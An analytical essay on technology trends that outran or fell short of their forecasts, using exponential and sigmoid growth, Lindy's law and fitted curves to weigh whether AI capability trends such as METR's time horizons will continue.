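# Technology trends that beat their forecasts: which continued, which stopped, and what they suggest about AI

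## What it means for a trend to beat its forecasts

A technology trend is a measured quantity that has changed in a regular way for years, such as the cost of sequencing a genome or the solar capacity installed worldwide each year. Forecasters have repeatedly missed some of these trends in the same direction. For about two decades, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes the annual *World Energy Outlook*, gave figures for future solar power that proved too low. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, also repeatedly underestimated oil and gas production from shale. An underprediction is a forecast of less progress than occurred, with too little growth or too small a fall in cost, and an overprediction is the reverse.

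After a long run of underpredictions, a forecaster might raise the next forecast because the old method evidently misses something, or keep it cautious on the thought that the trend must be near its end after running for so long. People have reasoned both ways about Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, an essay on computing hardware, treats the long history of false alarms about the law's end as a reason to distrust the next one, but adds that the law will eventually end.

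Some measures of AI have grown exponentially for years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. A METR researcher forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model reached roughly 12 hours, and the researcher judged the forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

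### Exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. Suppose a country installs 10 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in one year, and annual installations then grow by 30% a year. The country installs 13 GW the next year, 16.9 GW the year after, and about 138 GW in the tenth year after the first. A forecaster who saw the first increase of 3 GW and added 3 GW every year would expect 40 GW in that tenth year.

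A quantity that grows at a rate g per year doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 2.6 years at 30% growth. Modest differences in doubling time compound into large differences in outcome. A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows 32-fold in five years, while one that doubles every seven months, the pace METR reported for time horizons, grows about 380-fold.

Falling costs obey the same arithmetic. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, a statistical study of 53 technologies, write the cost at time t as

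p_t = p_0 e^(μt),

where p_0 is the starting cost and μ is the rate of change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. From 1980 to 2013 the price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year on average, which halves a price in roughly six and a half years.

Taking logarithms gives ln p_t = ln p_0 + μt, a straight line, so people usually draw such trends on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The scale can mislead people judging forecasts, though, because it makes large absolute misses look small. A forecast of 50 GW sits as far below an outcome of 100 GW as a forecast of 5 GW sits below an outcome of 10 GW, although the first miss is ten times larger.

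### Sigmoids

No quantity grows exponentially for ever. The usual picture of how growth gives out is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay on this debate, uses an epidemic as its example: cases multiply while almost everyone is still uninfected, then slow as the disease runs out of people. The commonest formula is the logistic curve,

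f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the gain per year stops rising and begins to shrink.

A quantity that starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000 will reach 31 after five years, while a true exponential would reach 32. The two will stand at 204 and 256 after eight years, 506 and 1,024 after ten, and 970 and 32,768 after fifteen. For the first five years the curves differ by at most about 3%, which is less than the measurement error in many real series. Somebody with only those five years of data could not tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of 100,000.

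This dispute has already arisen over AI data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own sigmoid fit had put it far in the future. Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

A long exponential can also consist of several sigmoids, one taking over from another. The airspeed record rose in this way, as propellers gave way to turbojets and later engines, each of which improved for a while and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues model AI capability similarly, as the product of two parts, the base model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. If both parts double in a year, the product quadruples. If one levels off while the other keeps doubling,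 the product only doubles, and when both have levelled off, it stops growing. On this account, how long the trend lasts depends on its drivers, the causes that keep it going, and on whether a new driver arrives before the old one levels off.

### Forecasts, projections and one-sided error

A forecast is what its maker thinks will happen, while a projection is what follows from given assumptions, which its maker may not believe. Both energy agencies say they publish projections. EIA, in its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), calls its figures "not statements of what will happen", and IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) says none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast.

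A projection can differ widely from a forecast. Suppose developers build 10 GW of wind power a year with a tax credit and would build 4 GW without it, and the credit expires next year. A projection based on current law gives 4 GW. An analyst who thinks there is an 80% chance that legislators will renew the credit should forecast 8.8 GW. If they do renew it and developers build 10 GW, the projection still followed correctly from its assumption, but anyone who relied on it planned for 6 GW too little.

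The Reference case, the central case of the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), assumes that current laws stay unchanged, so tax credits expire on schedule. Congress extended the wind and solar credits several times, and EIA cites this as one reason its renewable energy figures were too low. The same assumption usually makes its figures for energy intensity (energy used per dollar of output) too high, because new laws have generally reduced energy intensity.

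The IEA's Current Policies Scenario is deliberately cautious. It includes obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance, so the IEA says it tends to show slower adoption of new technologies than recent years have seen. As long as a fast trend holds, such a scenario will be too low every year. But the assumption of frozen policy does not explain every low projection. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, in which successive IEA projections of yearly solar installations start from the latest actual figure and then stay flat. Those projections come from a different scenario, in which governments renew policies that would otherwise expire.

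The direction of forecast errors matters as much as their size. Suppose the true value is 100 in each of five years. One forecaster predicts 110, 85, 105, 95 and 105, which average 100. These errors are random, so raising the next forecast would not make it more accurate. Another forecaster predicts 80, 75, 85, 80 and 80. These are all too low, and multiplying the next forecast by 1.25 would remove most of the error if conditions stay the same.

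It is easy to read too much into a streak. If each forecast had an independent, even chance of being too low, ten low ones in a row would come up about once in a thousand tries. But forecasts of the same trend are rarely independent. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift,

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

in which y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t and n_t is that year's random shock. Each shock stays in the series permanently. A surprise in 2010 therefore spoils every forecast of 2015 that anyone made before 2010, and ten low forecasts may amount to one surprise counted ten times. A streak becomes more telling if forecasters had time to see their earlier errors and went on making them.

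One-sided error can also mean overprediction. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, and so overpredicted progress. AI forecasts have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for one cybersecurity benchmark was 20 percentage points too low. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* mentions another measure on which survey respondents expected 88% and the result was 81%.

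### Performance, cost and output

Arguments about trends often mix quantities that have little in common beyond a rising or falling line.

Performance is how well a device does its job, such as the clock frequency of a processor (the number of cycles it runs per second) or the cruising speed of an airliner. It can stop improving because it reaches a physical limit or because buyers would rather have something else. Airlines wanted cheap seat-miles (one seat flown one mile), and speed was only one way to get them. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980), found that for more than twenty years after jets were introduced, nearly all gains in aircraft productivity had come from making aircraft larger.

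Cost is the money needed to make or buy one unit of a product, such as dollars per genome. It cannot fall below the cost of the materials, energy and labour required, but this limit may be hard to see while other costs are still falling. A cost trend also depends on which costs the analyst includes. The price of solar modules fell faster than the price of the other things a solar plant needs, so module prices overstated the fall in the cost of a finished plant.

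Deployment and output are amounts, such as gigawatts installed or barrels pumped. They depend on customers, permits, power lines and the price of what producers sell, so they can fall while the technology keeps improving. Each can be measured per year or as a running total, and people confuse the two. If the world installs 634 GW of solar power in one year and 547 GW in the next, yearly installations have dropped by 14%, but the total has grown by 547 GW, minus any capacity that owners retire.

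AI has trends of all three kinds. METR's time horizon measures performance, while a company's revenue is closer to a measure of deployment. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter. A year of growth at that rate would be an 80-fold rise, which the essay rejects as an absurd extrapolation. Slower revenue growth would be weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

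### How a trend ends

People say that a trend has "ended" in at least three situations, which have different consequences for a forecaster.

A trend may run into a physical limit. An epidemic can run out of people to infect. An engine design has a top speed, which for the ramjet is about 3,500 km/h, according to Astral Codex Ten. Engineers can sometimes calculate such a limit in advance, but only a different technology can get past it.

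Progress may also stop because further progress is no longer profitable. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, cruised at about 1,300 miles per hour, so physics did not limit airliners to the 500 to 600 miles per hour at which they settled. But the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an improved supersonic airliner would burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as existing subsonic jets. The same office's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* describes how, by 1980, manufacturers were designing their next airliners to use less fuel at about the same speed as existing subsonic jets. A change in prices could reverse a halt like this.

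The mildest way for a trend to end is to slow to a lower but still positive growth rate. If a quantity that has doubled every year starts growing by 20% a year instead, it will be about 2.5 times as large after five years. Continued doubling would have made it 32 times as large, and a complete stop would have left it unchanged, so forecasts of either outcome would be badly wrong.

Whether solar power's growth has continued or stopped can depend on whether we measure total capacity or yearly installations. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects yearly installations to fall in 2026 for the first time in over a decade, then grow more slowly than before and reach 632 GW in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level. If that is right, total capacity will still grow by more than 500 GW a year over the period.

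### The five cases

| Quantity | Period of fast change | Compared with | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power installed worldwide, GW per year (deployment) | 2000s to 2025 | IEA projections | Ran ahead of the projections for about two decades; the IEA expects a fall in 2026, then slower growth |
| US shale oil and gas production (output) | Gas from about 2008, oil from the early 2010s | EIA projections | Rose faster than projected, at times faster than in the case with abundant supply |
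| Processor clock frequency (performance) | 1980s to about 2004 | The chip industry's own plans | Stalled at a few gigahertz around 2005, far below the plans |
| Airliner cruising speed (performance) | 1926 to the 1960s | Sales estimates for supersonic airliners | Rose from 115 to about 600 miles per hour, then levelled off; manufacturers built 16 Concordes against estimates of 100 to 500 |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome (cost) | From 2001, fastest after about 2008 | The pace of Moore's law | Fell much faster than that pace for several years, then more slowly |

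Some comparisons in the table are weaker than others. People used Moore's law as a benchmark for genome costs, but it was never a forecast of them, and a sales estimate for Concorde is only an indirect forecast of speed. Clock frequency and airliner speed are also cases of overprediction, where people wrongly expected the old trend to continue. They belong with the underpredictions because a forecaster in the middle of a fast trend does not yet know whether forecasts will prove too low or too high.

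There are three views of what such precedents show. The first is that forecasters should expect a trend to continue by default. Astral Codex Ten supports this with Lindy's law, the rule that something should be expected to last about as long again as it already has, if nothing else is known about it. Others hold that every trend slows at some limit, and that a forecaster who studies what drives the trend can often see the limit coming. Sceptics reply that a handful of famous cases proves little either way, because people remember and retell the trends that proved forecasters wrong.

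## The view that a trend should be expected to continue

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, made the case for continuation in May 2026, in reply to people who dismiss AI forecasts by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that they do, but objects that "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". Someone who knows only that growth has a limit has no reason to assume the limit is just above the latest data point.

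Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who did roughly that. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, UN forecasters kept predicting that the fall was about to slow, but it continued. He adds that South Korea's rate may have levelled off in 2025, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. The other two examples are the IEA's solar projections and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. He chose all three because the forecasters were wrong, so the examples show that people can repeatedly predict a plateau too early, but not how often such predictions fail.

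Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what produces it. For an epidemic, that means knowing how fast the disease spreads, how readily patients recover and how many people can catch it. For AI, people know how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why models improve so regularly as developers add data and computing power.

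He therefore asks anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level to defend the claim in one of two ways. If they have a model of the process, they should present it, show that it accounts for data-centre growth and better algorithms, and say where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should explain why they don't expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

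### The argument from unknown drivers

Some advocates of extrapolation also distrust predicted limits because, they argue, nobody can list all of a trend's drivers. They think the same sequence recurs. Someone extends a curve and credits a particular driver. Critics correctly point out that this driver has a limit. For example, chipmakers run out of room for more transistors, or AI companies run short of good text. Then another driver that neither side had listed takes over, and the trend continues.

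The visible drivers of a trend often depend on something broader, such as the money to be made from any improvement. If one driver gives out, that incentive remains, and people look for a substitute. On this account, someone can correctly predict that a trend will continue while being wrong about what causes it. Obstacles are also easier to see than the ways around them, since many of those ways haven't been invented yet. An accurate list of obstacles can therefore make the end of a trend look closer than it is.

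Critics reply that nothing guarantees the next driver of progress will arrive on time. If progress is a stack of S-curves, there may be flat stretches between them, and the argument provides no way to estimate how long those last. AI research went through two slumps, usually dated 1974–80 and 1987–2000, though defenders of extrapolation answer that a graph of computer chess strength shows no obvious break in either. World population is a harder case for them. It looks exponential on a graph that starts in the year 1000, but its growth rate peaked about 60 years ago, and the total has since risen roughly linearly, by a billion about every twelve years.

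Advocates and critics of this view agree that growth must stop somewhere. A thousand people multiplying at 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. They also agree that one can rarely tell from early data where the limit is. They disagree about the starting assumption. Advocates say that extrapolation has a good record and deserves some weight even against a plausible argument that the trend will hit a limit. Critics ask which class of trends has that record, and how good it is. Some critics lean slightly towards assuming an early end by default, but in most cases would let knowledge of the mechanism behind a trend override that assumption.

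A few well-known successes don't answer the critics' question, and advocates can't claim much until they answer it. The argument is also hard to test if its defenders can change which quantity they are tracking partway through. When processor clock frequency stalled, chips kept gaining transistors, so someone who had forecast "better computers" could say the trend had continued, even though a forecast of rising clock frequency would have been wrong.

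### Lindy's law

Alexander's default for a black box is Lindy's law. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot gave it the name in 1982, after an anecdote about comedians' careers at Lindy's, a New York delicatessen. Its usual mathematical form is the Pareto distribution, in which long lifespans are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. With an exponent of 1, the chance that a trend's total lifespan T exceeds x years is

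P(T > x) = m / x,

where m is the shortest possible lifespan. Suppose the trend has already lasted t years. The chance that it lasts at least s more is the chance of reaching t + s divided by the chance of reaching t:

P(T > t + s | T > t) = (m / (t + s)) / (m / t) = t / (t + s).

The unknown m cancels, so the elapsed time is the only input. Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress, from 2019 to 2026. The chance that it continues for at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, as he reports.

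In his own example, a visitor reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, and knows nothing else about geysers. By the formula, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is about one in 900 million. If the last eruption had been ten minutes ago, the chance would be 60/70, or 86%.

By the same formula, a trend that has lasted t years has a 5% chance of ending within the next t/19 years and a 5% chance of lasting more than another 19t years. For a seven-year-old trend, the 90% interval for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years. That range is so wide that the rule is a weak guide to any single trend, even if every assumption behind it holds.

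#### The median and the mean

Setting t / (t + s) equal to one half gives s = t, so the median remaining life equals the elapsed time. Alexander also says that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it has already, and this is loose. The average remaining life is the area under the survival curve. Up to a cut-off of M years, that area is

∫₀ᴹ t / (t + s) ds = t ln(1 + M/t),

which grows without limit as M grows. For t = 7 it comes to 19 years if we ignore everything beyond a century, 35 years with a cut-off of a thousand years, and 83 with a cut-off of a million. The mean is infinite, because a small chance of an enormous lifespan dominates it.

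Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that the mean and the median cannot both equal the elapsed time. A mean equal to the age requires an exponent of 2, and the forecast then changes a good deal. With exponent α the chance of lasting s more years is (t / (t + s))^α, which gives these results for a trend seven years old:

| Exponent | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
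|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 21 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 22% | 7 years | Infinite |
| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |

A literal reading of "on average" requires the bottom row, where the chance that the trend ends within two years is nearly twice Alexander's.

One reason for choosing an exponent of 1 goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a trend runs the same risk k of ending in every year. If we knew k, the trend's age wouldn't affect how much longer we expected it to last. But we don't know k, and a long life is evidence that k has been small from the start. Ord averages the survival curve e^(−kt) over every k from 0 to some maximum K, treating all values as equally likely, and gets (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt). When t is large, this is very nearly 1/(Kt), a Pareto curve with exponent 1.

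This derivation also shows when the rule fails. If the risk is certain to stay above some minimum, the effect fades with time. If the risk grows in proportion to the trend's age, the exponent becomes 2, and if it grows exponentially, as it does for ageing humans, a longer past does not imply a longer future. A trend that is using up a finite resource, such as room to shrink a transistor, plausibly faces a growing risk, so the bottom row of the table may suit it better than the middle one, even if nobody knows where the limit is.

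#### What the law does for the burden of proof

Lindy's law is less friendly to continuation than Alexander's use of it suggests. Suppose AI time horizons keep doubling every seven months for as long as the trend lasts. A thousandfold increase takes about 5.8 years, and a seven-year-old trend has a 55% chance of lasting that long. A millionfold increase takes 11.6 years, and the chance is 38%. Somebody who flatly denies that AI will reach the first level does owe an argument, but so does somebody who flatly asserts that it will reach the second. (A trend that slowed without stopping could still get there later.)

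Alexander says that people who model AI progress in detail expect scaling to continue at its current rate for "another few years", and possibly speed up after that if AI helps to improve itself. His black-box median of seven years may well be longer than their estimate for the current pace, but a reader who trusts their models doesn't need the rule.

### When did the trend start?

The formula's only input is the elapsed time, which depends on the starting year the analyst chooses. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The start could equally be 2012, when a deep neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also describes the elapsed time as the time since the trend last changed shape, which allows a much later start. Another Astral Codex Ten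 essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists 2024 as the year of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. If that changed the pace of progress, the elapsed time is two years.

| Start | Years elapsed by 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median end | 90% interval for remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 | 9 months to 266 years |
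| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 2035 | 6 months to 171 years |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2033 | 4 months to 133 years |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2028 | 1 month to 38 years |

Dating the trend from 2012 or from 2019 makes a modest difference to how likely it is to continue. Dating it from 2024 lowers that chance from fairly high to about 50%. If any change of shape counts as an ending, the 50% chance of an ending includes the trend speeding up as well as levelling off.

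*New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same rule to the arrival of the next breakthrough. If t years have passed since the last one, the chance of another within the next s years is s / (t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important idea is nine more years, and there is a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is about five. On this reasoning, even people who think that language models are a dead end should take seriously the chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s. The essay adds that if scaling did stop working, companies would try the ideas they already had, and within months progress would resume from where it had stopped. This is the argument from unknown drivers again, with a guess about how long progress would stall, but the essay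 offers no past case in support of "months".

### Do we observe the trend at a random moment?

The other usual derivation of the rule comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of that life. If it does, the remaining time is between a third of the elapsed time and three times as much. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and predicted that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

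Gott later tried a 95% interval, from 1/39 to 39 times the age, on larger groups. Ord reports that of the 44 Broadway plays running on the day Gott's 1993 paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their intervals. Of 313 world leaders then in power, 94% left office within theirs. These results are less impressive than they sound because the top of each interval is 1,521 times the bottom.

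Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that the random-moment argument applies only while the age is unknown. Once you learn the age, he argues, the forecast depends on how many things of that kind survive from that age to a later one, and the random moment adds nothing. In 1999 Caves, a physicist, tested the point by collecting the ages of 24 dogs, picking out the six that were over ten, and offering to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him odds of two to one. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008.

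Ord explains why the rule can work for the plays and fail for the dogs. If you apply it to everyone in a population in every year of their lives, exactly half of the guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans. But the individual guesses are terrible, because the rule gives a ten-year-old ten more years and an eighty-year-old eighty more. Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale, such as the normal lifespan of a dog. For AI, the time it takes to build power stations and the size of the largest affordable training run might each set such a scale. Alexander might not disagree, since he recommends the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance".

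People also usually ask whether a trend will last after it has become famous, or when a disappointing result has started talk of a plateau, so the timing of the question is seldom random. The timing of Gott's visit to Berlin, by contrast, was unrelated to the Wall's prospects.

This view also assumes that time should be measured by the calendar. Alexander himself attacked that assumption in another context. The writer Freddie deBoer had argued that a human lifetime is such a small part of human history that it is unlikely to contain the most important events. Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that although asteroid strikes may be spread evenly over time, inventions follow technological and economic growth, much of which is recent. He put the chance that the most exciting technological advance so far fell within deBoer's lifetime at about 15%, compared with a few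 hundredths of one per cent if measured by calendar time.

The same objection applies to Lindy's law. Suppose the effort that goes into AI has doubled every year since 2019, and that a trend runs out with effort rather than time. The median forecast is then that the trend will continue until the total effort spent on it has doubled, which would take about one more year. Applying Lindy's law to calendar time instead gives seven more years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* cites the growing number of AI researchers as a reason to expect the next breakthrough sooner than Lindy's law implies. By the same reasoning, those researchers could also exhaust the current approach sooner.

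### Running the law backwards

One way to test the rule is to apply it to trends that have since ended. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a short essay, does this for the wheeled huts in which Victorian swimmers changed their clothes. The earliest evidence of them dates from 1735, and they had almost disappeared by the early 1920s, about 185 years later. For each year of that period, the essay forecasts the total lifespan from the current age, and counts the forecast as correct if it is within 25% of the true figure. Doubling the current age was correct only for forecasts made from 1805 to 1851, a quarter of the time. Multiplying it by 1.25 did best, and was correct 40% of the time.

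The rule would score a quarter for anything that ends, not only bathing machines, because doubling the age comes within 25% of the true lifespan whenever a thing is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life. The essay also scores a single number, although the rule gives a spread of probabilities. But the essay does show that the rule, awkwardly, gives its longest forecast just before the end.

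The table below applies the rule to three technology trends shortly before they stopped or were due to stop. The start dates for the clock-frequency and solar trends are round dates in the 1980s and 2000s, respectively.

| Trend | Start | Date of forecast | Chance of ending within 2 years | Median end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock frequency | 1985 | 2004 | 10% | 2023 | Stalled around 2005 |
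| Airliner cruising speed | 1926 | 1960 | 6% | 1994 | Levelled off in the 1960s |
| Growth in yearly solar installations | 2000 | 2025 | 7% | 2050 | The IEA expects a fall in 2026 |

Other start dates barely improve the forecasts. If the clock-frequency trend began in 1980, the chance of an end within two years drops to 8% and the median end date moves to 2028. If solar growth began in 2005, the chance is 9% and the median end date is 2045.

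If a quantity grows exponentially, the median forecast also implies that it will grow by the same factor again. Airliner speeds rose 5.2-fold between 1926 and 1960. Another 34 years at that rate would have brought them to about 3,100 miles per hour in 1994, more than twice the speed of Concorde.

These failures are weaker evidence against Lindy's law than they appear, because the forecast dates were chosen with hindsight. An event with a 7% chance should happen about once in fourteen tries, and looking at just the last year of each trend selects only those cases. The rule does better midway through a trend. In 1995 it would have put the median end of the clock-frequency trend at 2005, almost exactly right. Applied earlier, it predicts too early an end. In 1990 it would have given 1995 for clock frequency, and in 2005 it would have given 2010 for solar, counting from 2000, which is about 15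 years too soon. A forecaster who relied on it would have underpredicted solar growth for years, much as the IEA did, and would have become most confident in the trend just as it was about to turn.

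## The view that limits bend every trend and can be seen coming

Lindy's law uses only a trend's age and leaves out anything people know about what drives the trend. The rival view is that the causes of a trend have limits, and someone who understands them can say roughly where the curve will bend. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how readily a disease spreads can estimate how many people must catch it before new cases start to fall. Knowing how many weeks cases have been doubling adds very little to that estimate.

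Many people argue that limits bend every trend without claiming that the limits can be seen coming. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* argues that AI's growth will level off because every real exponential does, and suggests that the limit could be power and water, a financial crash or public disillusionment. It leaves open how many doublings will come first, which a forecaster needs to know.

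A forecaster can fill that gap by fitting a curve to the data and using it to estimate when the trend will bend, or by deducing the limit from the mechanism that produces the trend. Curve-fitting requires less knowledge, but it rarely works before the bend occurs.

### Reading the bend off the data

The logistic curve is the solution of the equation

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/L),

where N is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate at any moment, k(1 − N/L). The table shows what this means for a quantity that doubles every 12 months at first.

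| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the early rate | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 12.1 months |
| 10% | 90% | 13.3 months |
| 25% | 75% | 16 months |
| 50% | 50% | 24 months |

At 10% of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than a true exponential. The level is also only 10% below what the exponential would have reached, because the ratio between the two curves is also 1 − N/L.

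A forecaster has to infer the ceiling from that small slowdown. If growth has fallen to 90% of its early rate, the ceiling is ten times the current level. A forecaster who mismeasures it as 95% will put the ceiling at twenty times the current level, and one who measures 100% will find no ceiling.

Real measurements are often much noisier than this. METR (2026) puts the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction. A logistic curve doesn't fall that far below its early exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because errors in the tasks affect all the models together, but a 10% shortfall would still be very hard to see.

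Noise isn't the only problem. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that the logistic formula makes growth slow down steadily from the start, and that real processes need not behave this way. They write the growth rate as kH(N), where H falls from 1 to 0 as N approaches the ceiling, and consider the case

H(N) = min(1, 2 − 2N/L).

Here growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. While it is below 500, even someone with perfect data could not tell a ceiling of 1,000 from one of a million. A similar problem can arise when a new product spreads. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and their behaviour may reveal nothing about how many ordinary people will eventually want it.

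Fitted sigmoids also tend to put the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, each new fit placed it close to the date of the forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tend to settle at about twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating these estimates as a lower bound unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly.

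They give examples from oil and COVID-19. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. US production did peak in 1970 and stayed below that level for more than four decades. But world production kept rising, while many later forecasters announced that its peak was imminent. A July 2020 paper forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

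Knowing something about the process improves a fit. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. Their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they did not know the early growth rate and 1.04 when they did. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because they assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

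### The sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

The main recent attempt to find a bend in AI data is the paper by Ge and colleagues, dated 9 February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), using each model's release date as the time variable. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

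The fitted curve is at half its ceiling on that date. GPT-5 came out two months later and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The implied ceiling was therefore probably below four and a half hours.

Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising the squared error in minutes, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, a four-minute error on a model with a four-minute horizon adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error on GPT-5 adds nearly 190. The fit therefore depends mostly on the few models released in 2024 and 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair, and that they tested every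 curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Their second model, the product of a base part and a reasoning part, has the form

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d)),

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and b and r are sigmoids. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

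Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began improving faster at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, which is some independent support for treating reasoning as a separate driver. But the product of two sigmoids must level off whatever the data look like, so the data could affect only the date and height of the plateau. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave it to people who know the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming.

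#### What the next models did

The simple sigmoid failed almost immediately. METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the dataset left that model out. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published a figure for Claude Opus 4.6. It was 14.5 hours at first, as *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) recorded, and METR cut it to 12 hours in March after correcting a modelling mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the corrected estimates:

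| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

METR had enlarged its set of tasks by then, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the ones in the paper, but the gap is too large for that change to explain. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is above the implied ceiling.

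The original exponential was also too low. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about four hours by February 2026 and five by April, but the best models measured 12 and 17.4 hours. The two-part model followed METR's exponential over those months, so its forecasts were too low even before its plateau was due. This series can't show whether a plateau arrived in July, because METR last added a model, Mythos Preview, in May.

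Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, rather than to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They have a case about fragility. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's newer data, and all four fitted about equally well. The ordinary exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, a faster-than-exponential curve reached it in November 2027, and a curve with a ceiling almost never did. On this evidence, a good fit can't justify confidence in any of the curves.

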